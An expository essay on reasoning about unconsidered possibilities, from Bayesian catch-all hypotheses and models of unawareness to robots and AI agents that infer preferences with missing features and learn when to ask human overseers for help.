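A reasoner who accepts that something may be missing could try to reserve some probability for it. Stanford (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, connects his argument with this idea. The catch-all hypothesis, C, is the hypothesis that none of the theories stated so far is true. If H is the only stated theory, Bayes' rule becomes

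P(H | D) = P(H)P(D | H) / [P(H)P(D | H) + P(C)P(D | C)]

The difficulty is P(D | C), the probability of the data if the catch-all is true. Suppose Darwin had assigned a probability of 80 per cent to pangenesis and 20 per cent to the catch-all, and that his data had a probability of one half under pangenesis. His confidence in pangenesis should then have fallen to 67 per cent if the data were certain under the catch-all, but risen to 99.5 per cent if their probability under it was only 1 per cent.

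He had no way to choose between these figures. The catch-all covers Galton's theory, modern genetics and countless theories in which children do not resemble their parents at all. P(D | C) is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is, and nobody can judge the plausibility of theories they have not thought of.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reviews two earlier responses. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including the catch-all but giving it no numerical probability. In 1992 John Earman discussed treating it as a reserve of probability from which each new theory receives a share. He was not satisfied, because later theories would get less and less. If the reserve starts at 10 per cent and each new theory receives half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.01 per cent.

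Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony in their proposal, open-minded Bayesianism. The reasoner believes that the catch-all might be true but assigns it no probability. All her other probabilities are conditional on the truth being on her current list of theories. When she thinks of a new theory, she adds it to the list, decides what probability it should have had at the start, and recalculates using the evidence she already has.

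In one example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 per cent in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one. The evidence therefore favours "careless" by 3.2 million to one. But both probabilities are tiny, so she wonders whether her test strips might be contaminated. Contaminated strips would be certain to give five positives. If she considered contamination and a careless kitchen equally likely before the tests, contamination is now 3,125 times as likely.

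Jaynes had fixed his widget-testing robot in a similar way. Open-minded Bayesianism also makes explicit that the inspector's earlier near-certainty depended on her list of explanations. The drawback is that she never has an unconditional opinion about the kitchen. The method also doesn't supply the new idea or a rule for when to look for one. The inspector's clue was that every explanation on her list fitted badly. Darwin had no such clue, because pangenesis seemed to fit well.

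Re-using old evidence is also dangerous because, after any set of results, someone can invent a theory that fits them perfectly. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that a reasoner who keeps adding theories in this way can fail to settle on the truth even after the true theory is on her list. Its proposed repair gives a new theory no advantage for fitting old data. The inspector would then have to test her contamination theory on new evidence, for example by dipping a strip in clean water.

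### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

At first, it did not occur to the inspector that the strips might be contaminated. Economists and logicians have found that their usual mathematical tools cannot describe this kind of unawareness.

The usual tool is a state space, a list of every way the world might be. Each statement corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. A person knows a statement if it is true in every state she considers possible.

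Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use the example of someone who plans a house without foreseeing that city rules might forbid the driveway. The economist Oliver Hart had made this mistake with his own home. Let E be the statement that the rules forbid it. Dekel and colleagues set three conditions for being unaware of E:

- She does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
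- She can never know that she is unaware of E in particular.
- She is also unaware of being unaware of E.

A fourth condition is standard for knowledge, namely that she knows anything that is true in every state. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, gives the proof in one line. U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E, K means "knows", ¬ means "not", S is the set of all states and ∅ is the empty set:

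U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

Suppose the homeowner is unaware of E. By the third condition, she is also unaware that she is unaware of E. By the first, she then does not know the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of E". But by the second, this statement is true in every state, so by the fourth she must know it, which is a contradiction. So there is no state in which she is unaware of anything.

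Giving up the fourth condition does not help much. If we make another standard assumption, that she knows whatever follows from what she knows, then being unaware of even one thing means she knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues suggest dropping an assumption they call "real states", which is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The assumption makes sense for the economist who builds the model. But the same states are supposed to describe the world as the homeowner sees it, and the driveway rule is neither true nor false in her picture because it does not appear there.

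Later models therefore represent each person's view with its own, less detailed set of states. Schipper illustrates one, which he developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier, using a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would cost $20 a share, and a potential buyer has thought of an innovation that would add $20. The full space has four states, one for each combination. The owner's space has two, with and without the lawsuit, and the buyer's has two, with and without the innovation. Each also believes the other has thought of neither, so the model needs another space with a single state.

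*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the view that the old models had failed. It distinguishes three meanings of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces can represent two of them.

All these models make it possible to reason consistently about blind spots, but they do not help an unaware person find her own. An economist modelling the homeowner has to know about the driveway rule already, and showing her the finished model would make her aware of it.

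### What happens to old beliefs

Once the homeowner does hear of the rule, she needs to revise her beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where π₀ and π₁ are her probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events she had already thought of.

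Suppose she was sure that her house would be late and had thought of three possible main causes. She then learns about the city rules and gives them a probability of 20 per cent:

| Main cause of delay | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | 60% | 48% |
| Late materials | 30% | 24% |
| Builder's illness | 10% | 8% |
| City rules | – | 20% |

The rule shrinks each old figure by a fifth to make room for the new possibility, so bad weather is still twice as likely as late materials. Ordinary Bayesian learning works the other way, ruling possibilities out and scaling up the rest. She has to supply the 20 per cent herself, because the rule for adding a possibility does not determine it.

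The rule is sensible when the new possibility has no bearing on the choice between the old ones, but it can fail otherwise, as it does for the food inspector. Before she thought of contamination, "careless" was 3.2 million times as likely as "careful". Now she is almost certain that the strips are contaminated, in which case their results are no evidence about the kitchen. If she had no opinion about the kitchen before the tests, she should return to roughly even odds.

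Defenders of the rule can answer that her original hypotheses were really "careful kitchen, working strips" and "careless kitchen, working strips". Wenmackers and Romeijn's calculation does preserve the ratio between the probabilities of those two. But she could describe her hypotheses that way only after noticing the assumption about the strips. To apply the rule safely, she would have to know which of her old beliefs rested on assumptions she had never noticed.

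How she learns of a possibility can matter too. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) offers a model that does not require fixed ratios and applies it to cases where one person tells another something. If a builder mentions illness on site, he draws attention to that possibility and gives some evidence that it is real.

### Expecting to be surprised

These rules all apply after someone has thought of the new idea. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson propose a rule that applies beforehand, called awareness reflection. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) summarises it as the principle that a person's present confidence should equal the confidence she expects to have after any growth in awareness she anticipates.

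Suppose Darwin had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that someone would propose a rival theory good enough to cut his confidence in pangenesis to 20 per cent, and had expected to be 90 per cent confident otherwise. His average future confidence would have been 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 90, or 69 per cent, and he should have been 69 per cent confident already. He could have done this calculation without knowing what the rival theory would be, but he would have needed a way to estimate the 30 per cent chance.

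Awareness of unawareness can affect what people do as well as what they believe. In Karni and Vierø's (2014) theory of choice, people have beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences, and they attach a value to consequences they cannot describe and that may not exist.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies the idea to people who learn about cause and effect by acting. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and the locals start breeding them. On the paper's scale, the governor expects a result of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. His model had no way to produce more snakes, so he learns that it was wrong.

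In another example, an imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never learns that it would rise without the prayer. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, because the tribe's best action, given its beliefs, produces only evidence that fits those beliefs.

To describe people who suspect that their beliefs are incomplete, they calculate the value of an action *a* as

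value(a) = ξ(a) × v* + [1 − ξ(a)] × ordinary expected value of *a*

Here ξ(a) is the person's guess at the chance that the action will produce something her model cannot explain, and v* is her guess at the value of learning it. The ordinary expected value covers the outcomes she can foresee, including later benefits.

Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 to the tribe and praying costs 1, so each day is worth 9. If each future day counts for 90 per cent as much as the day before it, praying forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9), or 90. Skipping one morning and then going back to prayer is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81, if the tribe's beliefs are right. Assume also that praying never produces a surprise. Skipping is then worthwhile if

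ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × 81 > 90

The answer depends heavily on the guesses, and on how burdensome the ritual is:

| Guessed value of a surprise, v* | Chance of surprise needed if praying costs 1 | Chance needed if praying costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Never worthwhile | 6% |
| 100 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 8% | 1.1% |

The true value of a surprise is 100, since the tribe would get a sunrise every day without having to pray. Even if the tribe estimates this value correctly, it should skip the easy ritual only if it thinks a surprise is about as likely as not. Halpern and colleagues point out that the unknown is attractive mainly when the known options are poor. A comfortable false belief can therefore last indefinitely, even among people who know they might be missing something.

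Halpern and colleagues do not explain where the two guesses should come from. The first could be based on a record of past surprises, much as butterfly counts are used to estimate the chance of catching a new species. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) draws on such methods, including a formula from population genetics, to describe beliefs about encountering something new. If the tribe had dropped 20 other customs and been surprised five times, it might guess that dropping this one had a 25 per cent chance of bringing a surprise. But it would have to decide that those customs were similar enough to this one, and 25 per cent would still be too low to justify skipping such an easy ritual.

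The value of a surprise is harder to guess. The tribe could average the value of its past surprises, but a short record would probably contain no very rare ones, and a single rare surprise could be good or bad enough to outweigh all the others. The governor's surprise left him worse off than if he had done nothing.

The tribe could avoid both guesses if it had neighbours who slept late and still saw the sun rise.

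## Robots that lack a feature people care about

A model of what someone wants can have a blind spot too. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup across a table. The person beside it wants the cup to stay close to the table, so she pushes the arm down. The robot can learn from pushes, but its designers gave it no way to represent a preference about height above the table, so it has to interpret the push as a request about something else.

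*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had earlier shown how such an explanation goes wrong. In its example, a person pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm. The robot does track its height above the table, so it concludes that she wants the cup lower and changes its path.

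### How a robot infers what someone wants

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions and so states what an artificial agent should aim at. Working one out from a person's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Bobu and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better, and calculate the cost of a movement as

C = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are measurable properties of the movement, such as its speed or its distance from a laptop. The weights θ represent how much the person cares about each feature. The robot's hypothesis space is the set of all weights it can consider, and none of them can directly represent a preference about a feature the robot lacks.

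People are not perfectly precise, so the robot assumes that they tend to choose low-cost actions but sometimes miss. The usual formula is

P(u | θ, β) = e^(−βC(u)) / Σ e^(−βC(u′))

where *u* is the push she made and the sum covers every push she could have made. β measures how consistently she chooses. At zero she pushes at random, and at very high values she always picks the cheapest push. The robot then updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

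Many systems keep a full probability distribution over θ, which might seem enough to protect them. But the distribution only divides belief among the listed objectives. Suppose a robot considers two objectives, and the person can push in three ways:

| Push | Cost under objective 1 | Cost under objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

She chooses C. If β is fixed at 2, the formula gives this choice a probability of 0.018 under either objective. The robot's belief therefore stays evenly split between the two objectives, as if she had not pushed at all, when it should doubt both.

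Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with θ. With β at 0.1, the probability of C is 0.31. If the robot initially gives β values of 2 and 0.1 equal probability, her choice of C raises the probability of 0.1 to about 95 per cent. The robot still cannot tell which objective is right, but it has learned that neither explains her choice well. When β is low for every objective, the robot can stop and ask her what she meant.

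A low β literally means that she is careless. But if she chooses C ten times in a row, carelessness doesn't explain her choices either, because someone pushing completely at random would do this only once in 59,049 attempts. She is being careful about something the robot cannot represent. The robot won't discover this just by inferring β. It will only become surer of the lowest value on its list, much as Jaynes's robot became sure that a third of the widgets were bad. Somebody has to check whether any value of β makes ten identical pushes plausible.

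### Tests with a real arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The three features in the robot's model were efficiency, distance to the table and distance from the laptop. The model included 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | In the robot's model? | What the robot inferred |
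|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No weights favoured, and very low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some people, "avoid the laptop" with high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

The third result is a false negative. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept clear of the person also kept clear of the laptop, so a listed feature, distance from the person, could stand in for the missing one, distance from the laptop. Similarly, a slightly wrong orbit for Uranus could hide part of Neptune's pull. Other demonstrators took a short path that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

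The fourth result is closer to a false alarm. The designers had measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every moment, so the ideal movement dropped straight down and then slid along just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot had the right feature, but good demonstrations looked sloppy because its formula did not match what people meant by "close".

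Pushes during a task leave too little time for the full calculation, so Bobu and colleagues estimated β from wasted effort:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the actual push, and ‖u*‖ is the strength of the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. *k* is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ sets how much effort counts. If she wanted the cup lower, she would push straight down. A mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower it, which suggests that she wanted something else. In recordings from another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting.

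The final study compared two learning methods, again with 12 people. In some tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. One method always assumed that the robot's features could explain a push. The other estimated β and learned less from pushes that the features explained poorly. The second method ended significantly closer to the desired movement when the relevant feature was missing, and did no worse when it was present.

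Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the second method. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding them. One would expect this, because a robot with no concept of a cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright, even if it detects that it cannot explain a push. It can only avoid spoiling the rest of the movement. Ignoring an unexplained push is sensible when the result is a tilted cup, but it would be a bad policy if the person were pushing the arm away from a child.

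### Why a low β can be missing or misleading

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation is that a robot may explain a person's push fairly well even when its model lacks the feature that person cares about. The more features the model has, the more likely some combination of weights will fit the push, and any remaining error then looks like slight clumsiness. Adding features therefore makes a gap less likely but harder to notice. The only remedy they see is more data, and more varied data, until no single wrong objective can explain it all. Similarly, astronomers can adjust a dark matter halo to fit one kind of evidence, so they check it against several.

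A low β also does not show which part of the model is wrong. The model may be missing a feature, or its formula for how people choose may be wrong. In the example with three pushes, the person might choose C every time because she cannot reach far enough to make the other two.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan study mistakes of this second kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong about the options she was choosing between, even though its model is missing no features.

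If a person does something the robot thought was impossible, the error is immediately obvious. Freedman and colleagues therefore focused on cases where the person chose an option that the robot knew they had, and simulated these in small grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. The typical loss was zero, because the robot's mistake usually did not change its route. The worst results came when the robot wrongly believed that the person had turned down a better option. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst one available for what they really want, and the robot infers the opposite of their preferences.

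Another experiment used a bias that real people might have. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" suggests an ending, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The only route that avoided the lava did not end at the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected the safe route, and it inferred badly wrong preferences as a result.

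### Good predictions from the wrong values

A model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a student revises every evening for 99 days and takes an exam on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys revising is right on 99 of those days. A model in which she wants to pass the exam could be less accurate if it is slightly wrong about how she plans her time. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would then pick the first and expect her to keep revising after the exam.

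Her values are a latent variable because nobody observes them directly. The residual that would expose the error appears only on the one day that matters, and it will barely affect the total if the system scores all days equally. If the system is built from short snapshots of many people's behaviour, its data might not include that day.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far behaviour can depart from the assumed formula before the inferred values go wrong. An error in β alone is harmless if the robot has unlimited data and can represent the true reward function. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

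Other errors are much more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. Even a tiny error in the discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, can put some inferred reward functions at least about 0.5 from the truth, however small the error is. The same is true of errors about the effects of actions.

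To see why, suppose the robot assumes that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. It then cannot tell a reward function from one that adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every move from situation *s* to situation *s′*, where Φ gives each situation any number at all. Over a whole course of action these additions cancel, apart from a constant fixed by the starting point. But if the person's real rate is γ′, each move leaves behind (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). The difference between the rates may be tiny, but Φ can be large enough to swamp everything she cares about.

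This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often real inferences go this wrong. The error is still hard to detect, because the mistaken reward function can fit the person's behaviour exactly, leaving no residual and no sign of the error in β. Researchers could avoid the problem by ruling out the troublesome reward functions in advance, but they would have to be sure they had not ruled out the true one.

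### Treating a designer's silence as a gap

In inverse reward design, as Bobu and colleagues summarise it, a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, whereas robots usually treat it as a complete statement. The robot assumes only that following the reward function would produce roughly the right behaviour in the particular settings the designer had in mind.

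Suppose a designer tests a gardening robot in gardens with grass and paths but no flower beds. The reward function leaves out flower beds, so an ordinary robot would assume that crossing them doesn't affect the reward and drive through them. But the designer would have written the same function whether or not flower beds mattered, so the omission isn't evidence either way. If the robot considers it equally likely that crossing a bed lowers the reward by 0 or by 10, the expected loss is 5, so a detour that lowers the reward by 2 is better.

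The robot becomes cautious when it encounters a feature that was absent when the designer wrote the rule. It doesn't need to observe an anomaly first, so it can act before any damage is done. But it must be able to tell a flower bed from grass and must already allow for the possibility that the difference matters. Bobu and colleagues make the same criticism of all such methods, which still assume that what the person wants is in the robot's hypothesis space.

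### Disagreement among raters

Companies train language models partly on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The standard approach gives each answer a single score *r* and applies the noisy-choice formula to two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If raters split evenly between two answers, both answers get the same score, just as they would if every rater were indifferent. But half the raters may be judging helpfulness and the other half caution. If the data don't record which standard each rater used, the difference in standards is called hidden context.

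A set of comparisons can reveal hidden context, even though a split in one comparison cannot. Suppose all raters score a dull answer 0 and a good one 2, while half score a divisive answer 4 and the rest score it −4. The divisive answer beats the dull one half the time, so the two look equal. But against the good answer, the dull one wins 12 per cent of comparisons and the divisive one wins 44 per cent. A single score for the divisive answer would have to be 0 to explain its results against the dull answer and about 1.8 to explain its results against the good one.

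Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range marks an answer that people disagree about for reasons missing from the data but, like a low β, does not identify those reasons. Asking the same raters the same question again would at least separate careless raters, who change their answers, from raters with different standards, who tend to repeat theirs.

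### Robots that ask, and models that propose

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot work out what to ask about, because asking people whether it has missed anything leaves them to think of it. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour that either does or does not aim at that feature.

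High variation may mean that she doesn't care about the laptop, or that she does care but was too busy with the cup to show it. To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. If β is near zero for the laptop, every weight on the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not help. The robot therefore says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that distance in mind.

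In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's preferences significantly better from these questions than from random questions or passively collected demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing which pairs of movements to ask people to compare. However, both methods start from a list of candidate features and find those that the robot has but the person neglected to demonstrate, which is the reverse of the problem with the cup and the table.

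*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the list itself change. Its system, FLEX, responds to spoken corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" in three steps:

- **Add.** A language model judges whether the robot's current features can account for the correction. If not, it names a new one and writes code to measure it, here distance from the laptop.
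- **Generalise.** The model guesses the broader aim and widens the feature to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
- **Mask.** The model goes through the features one by one and removes any that no longer seem relevant.

The tests compared FLEX with a method that could only add features, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In a simple grid world, the add-only method scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX did consistently better than the alternatives in the grid world, on a simulated arm and on a real one. The experiments used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so newer models might well make better guesses.

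The first step comes close to identifying a missing value, because it gives the robot a new feature. But it depends mostly on the person, who notices the mistake and mentions the laptop, and on a language model that already has the word. If she had only pushed the arm, the robot would have had much less information. She also cannot correct a mistake that neither she nor the model recognises.

The other two steps are riskier than the first. A person may care about a laptop because her thesis is on it, but not about the old calculator next to it. Masking treats features that seem irrelevant to the correction as unimportant, but people usually speak up only about what is going wrong. Inverse reward design is more cautious here because it does not treat silence as indifference.

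### When a value comes apart

A robot's list of features can become inadequate after it learns a value, even if the list was complete at the time. Suppose a household robot learns never to throw away a family photograph when all the photographs are prints in albums. Then the family scans them, and one picture now exists as a print, three identical files and an edited version with a stranger removed. The robot could keep every copy, keep one copy of each picture, or protect only the prints, and all three rules fit everything it saw while learning.

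Some AI safety researchers call this model splintering. An old model used one concept where a more detailed model needs several, and a value that relied on the concept no longer gives a clear answer. More precisely, let *q* turn a description in the new model into one in the old model by dropping the extra detail. A new reward function R* continues the old one, R, if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation *e* that the old model covered. The value has splintered if several natural continuations disagree about situations that the new model allows.

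A robot could check whether the natural continuations agree as soon as its model of the world changes, before it deletes any files. If they agree, it can carry on, and if they disagree, it should be cautious or ask. The difficulty is deciding which continuations count as natural. Some contrived continuation will always disagree, such as "keep every photograph except this one", so a robot that counted them all would never stop asking. The check also works only once the robot's new model contains the relevant distinction. A robot that cannot tell an edited photograph from the original will not notice that the family might care about the difference.

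The family may not know the answer either. If they have always cared more about the prints than the files, they could tell the robot, but if they have never thought about it, there is no settled preference for the robot to discover yet.

### Nothing to point a telescope at

Researchers usually have to create the standard for judging whether a robot has learned a missing feature, whereas astronomers with different views of Uranus's orbit could all agree that Neptune existed once Galle had seen it. In their user study, Bobu and colleagues first showed participants the movement they were supposed to teach, because people might otherwise have wanted different things, leaving no common standard for scoring the robot. In simulations, researchers write the true reward function themselves, but nobody has written one for a real household.

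The obvious substitutes are what people do, what they say and what they would choose after careful thought, and these can conflict. A man might keep smoking even if offered a cure for his addiction that always worked. He may value smoking, be in denial about the harm or be convinced that he would start again. These explanations can predict the same choices in a very wide range of situations, so watching him for longer may not show which is correct. If he says he wishes he could stop, giving his words more weight than his behaviour means deciding what should count as his values, which no measurement of him can settle.

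Measuring a value can also change it. Merker and colleagues describe their robot's question as an intervention because it directs the person's attention to a feature. This lets the robot distinguish neglect from indifference, but someone who had never thought about the laptop might start avoiding it just because the robot mentioned it.

People can at least test the narrower claim that the robot now behaves in a way its user accepts. If the robot has found the missing feature, its user should stop correcting it. But she might also stop because she has got used to how it carries the cup, or because pushing it never seemed to help.

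## Agents and overseers who each see what the other cannot

The coffee-carrying robot could not represent something its user wanted, and a self-driving car can likewise be unable to represent something on the road. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent that learns in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road it cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator will not help, but a passenger can see the ambulance and object when the car keeps driving. The passenger is then acting as an overseer, a person or system that evaluates, corrects or supervises an AI system.

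### One bad report and a hundred good ones

Several real situations can look identical to the agent, which treats them all as one state, *s*. Let π(s) be the action it takes there. For each real situation *r*, let A(r, π(s)) be 1 if the action is unacceptable and 0 if it is fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call *s* a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation *r* that looks like *s*

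They apply the term to the state in which the agent goes wrong, not to the feature it lacks.

A single accurate report of a bad action therefore proves that a state is a blind spot. Good reports never prove that it isn't one, because the next white vehicle could be the first ambulance. They do make a blind spot less likely, by an amount that depends on how rare the dangerous case is. Suppose 10 per cent of states are blind spots, and that in a blind spot a fraction *b* of reports are bad. After *n* good reports and no bad ones, the probability that the state is a blind spot is

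0.1(1 − b)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − b)ⁿ + 0.9]

If one in 50 large white vehicles is an ambulance, a hundred good reports lower the probability from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If one in 1,000 is, they lower it only to about 9 per cent.

### A map of where to ask for help

The agent can gather reports through corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the agent acts while the overseer watches and steps in when necessary. With demonstrations, the overseer acts and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. Demonstrations are usually easier to collect, but a difference does not always mean the agent would have made a mistake, since slowing down and changing lanes might both be acceptable.

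Reports on the same state often conflict. Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine them with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard statistical procedure. It starts by treating the share of bad reports on a state as the probability that the state is a blind spot. It then uses these probabilities to estimate how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe states each produce bad reports. It revises the probabilities using those estimates, and repeats the process until they settle. Because the algorithm assumes one rate of bad reports for all blind spots, it will give overconfident estimates for a state where the danger is much rarer than usual.

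A classifier then learns which of the agent's existing features are associated with blind spots, so it can estimate the risk in states nobody has reported on. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by calling every state safe. To prevent this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train it on extra copies of the blind-spot examples. They also set a threshold so that it flags roughly as many states as they would expect from the reports. In a flagged state, the agent asks the overseer what to do.

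The agent could instead change its own behaviour after a bad report, but it can choose only one action for everything that looks like a large white car. It would have to pull over for all of them or for none.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, with a computer program as the overseer. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They added bad fruit that the agent could not tell from good fruit, and it lost 100 points for being directly underneath. In Flappy Bird, the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes. Some pipes were copper and caused dangerous winds, so the bird had to approach them low, but the agent could not tell copper from steel. These are the Flappy Bird results with a lenient overseer, who objected only to the costlier mistakes:

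| How the agent decided when to ask | Score | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 13 | 100% |
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Map from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Map from demonstrations, counting every difference as a mistake | −186 | 23% |
| Map from demonstrations, after the overseer reviewed the differences | −373 | 5% |

With the map from corrections, the agent closed more than half the gap between never asking and always asking, although it asked only about one time in seven. The result in the last row is worse than never asking, even though the agent had more accurate information than in the row above. The overseer had reviewed the agent's early moves and confirmed that they were acceptable, so the agent stopped asking at that stage, flew high, and reached places that no demonstration had covered. In the row above, counting harmless differences as mistakes had made the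 agent cautious enough to avoid this problem.

Corrections also leave a gap in what the agent learns. The overseer steers the agent away before it reaches real danger, so the agent gets no reports from the most dangerous states and doesn't know to ask for help if it starts in one. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, fixed much of this by having the agent learn which states tend to follow which, then copy each bad report forward to the states it would probably have reached if nobody had stepped in. This improved the agent's scores in both games.

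They also tried a less skilled demonstrator, who chose any acceptable action instead of the best one. In Catcher, the resulting map ranked a blind spot as riskier than a safe state 96 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the map from perfect demonstrations. Yet the agent's score fell from 45 to −10. It had underestimated how common blind spots were, so it set its threshold for asking too high and asked about half as often.

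### When the gap leaves no trace in what the agent can see

The classifier can work only if blind spots correlate with features the agent already has. An agent with no concept of an ambulance may still detect size and colour, so it could learn to ask for help near large white vehicles.

Both games had this correlation built in. Bad fruit fell only on the right side of the screen, and the agent knew where the fruit was. The copper pipes were dangerous when close to the ground, and the agent knew their height. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, every fruit would carry the same risk, and the agent would have to ask about all of them or none. The experiments therefore show that the method can find a correlation that exists, but not how often real blind spots have one.

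A correlation can also fail when the agent moves somewhere new. If a car's map of its blind spots came from a city with white ambulances, then in a city with yellow ones the car would ask about white delivery vans and not about the ambulances. Even where the map works, the agent learns only that something about large white vehicles matters, and still can't tell which of them is an ambulance.

No people took part in either set of experiments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect human overseers to cause further problems, such as reacting late, which would lead the agent to attribute a mistake to the wrong action.

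### What an agent can notice alone

An agent without an overseer can still compare what happens with what it expected. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) used agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Developers usually discard this model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running, had it predict 16 steps ahead, and measured the average difference between its predictions and what the agent then observed.

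Raising gravity by 50 per cent made a simulated walking figure fall to its knees, and its prediction error rose each time it fell again. Tripling the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow more than doubled the arm's prediction error. The error was largest in the elbow's own rotation, so it helped to locate the fault as well as detect it. When a real quadcopter was hit with a broomstick, its prediction error peaked and then returned to normal.

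These changes were sudden and affected what the agent could measure. An ambulance would cause no unusual prediction error until it did something a large white car would not, such as crossing on a red light. In Catcher, bad fruit looks like good fruit to the agent, so the model could predict everything the agent sees and still be wrong about the score. The agent would discover the error only by losing points. For a similar reason, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that software for spotting unusual inputs is not enough, because it needs the very features that would make the input look unusual.

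Gradual changes are harder to detect. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a slowly growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and monitored their prediction errors with three kinds of detector. Each detector almost never fired until the sensor error grew faster than a sharp threshold rate, above which it nearly always fired. More accurate world models did not lower this threshold, because the detectors compared each prediction error with the model's usual errors, which also shrank as accuracy improved.

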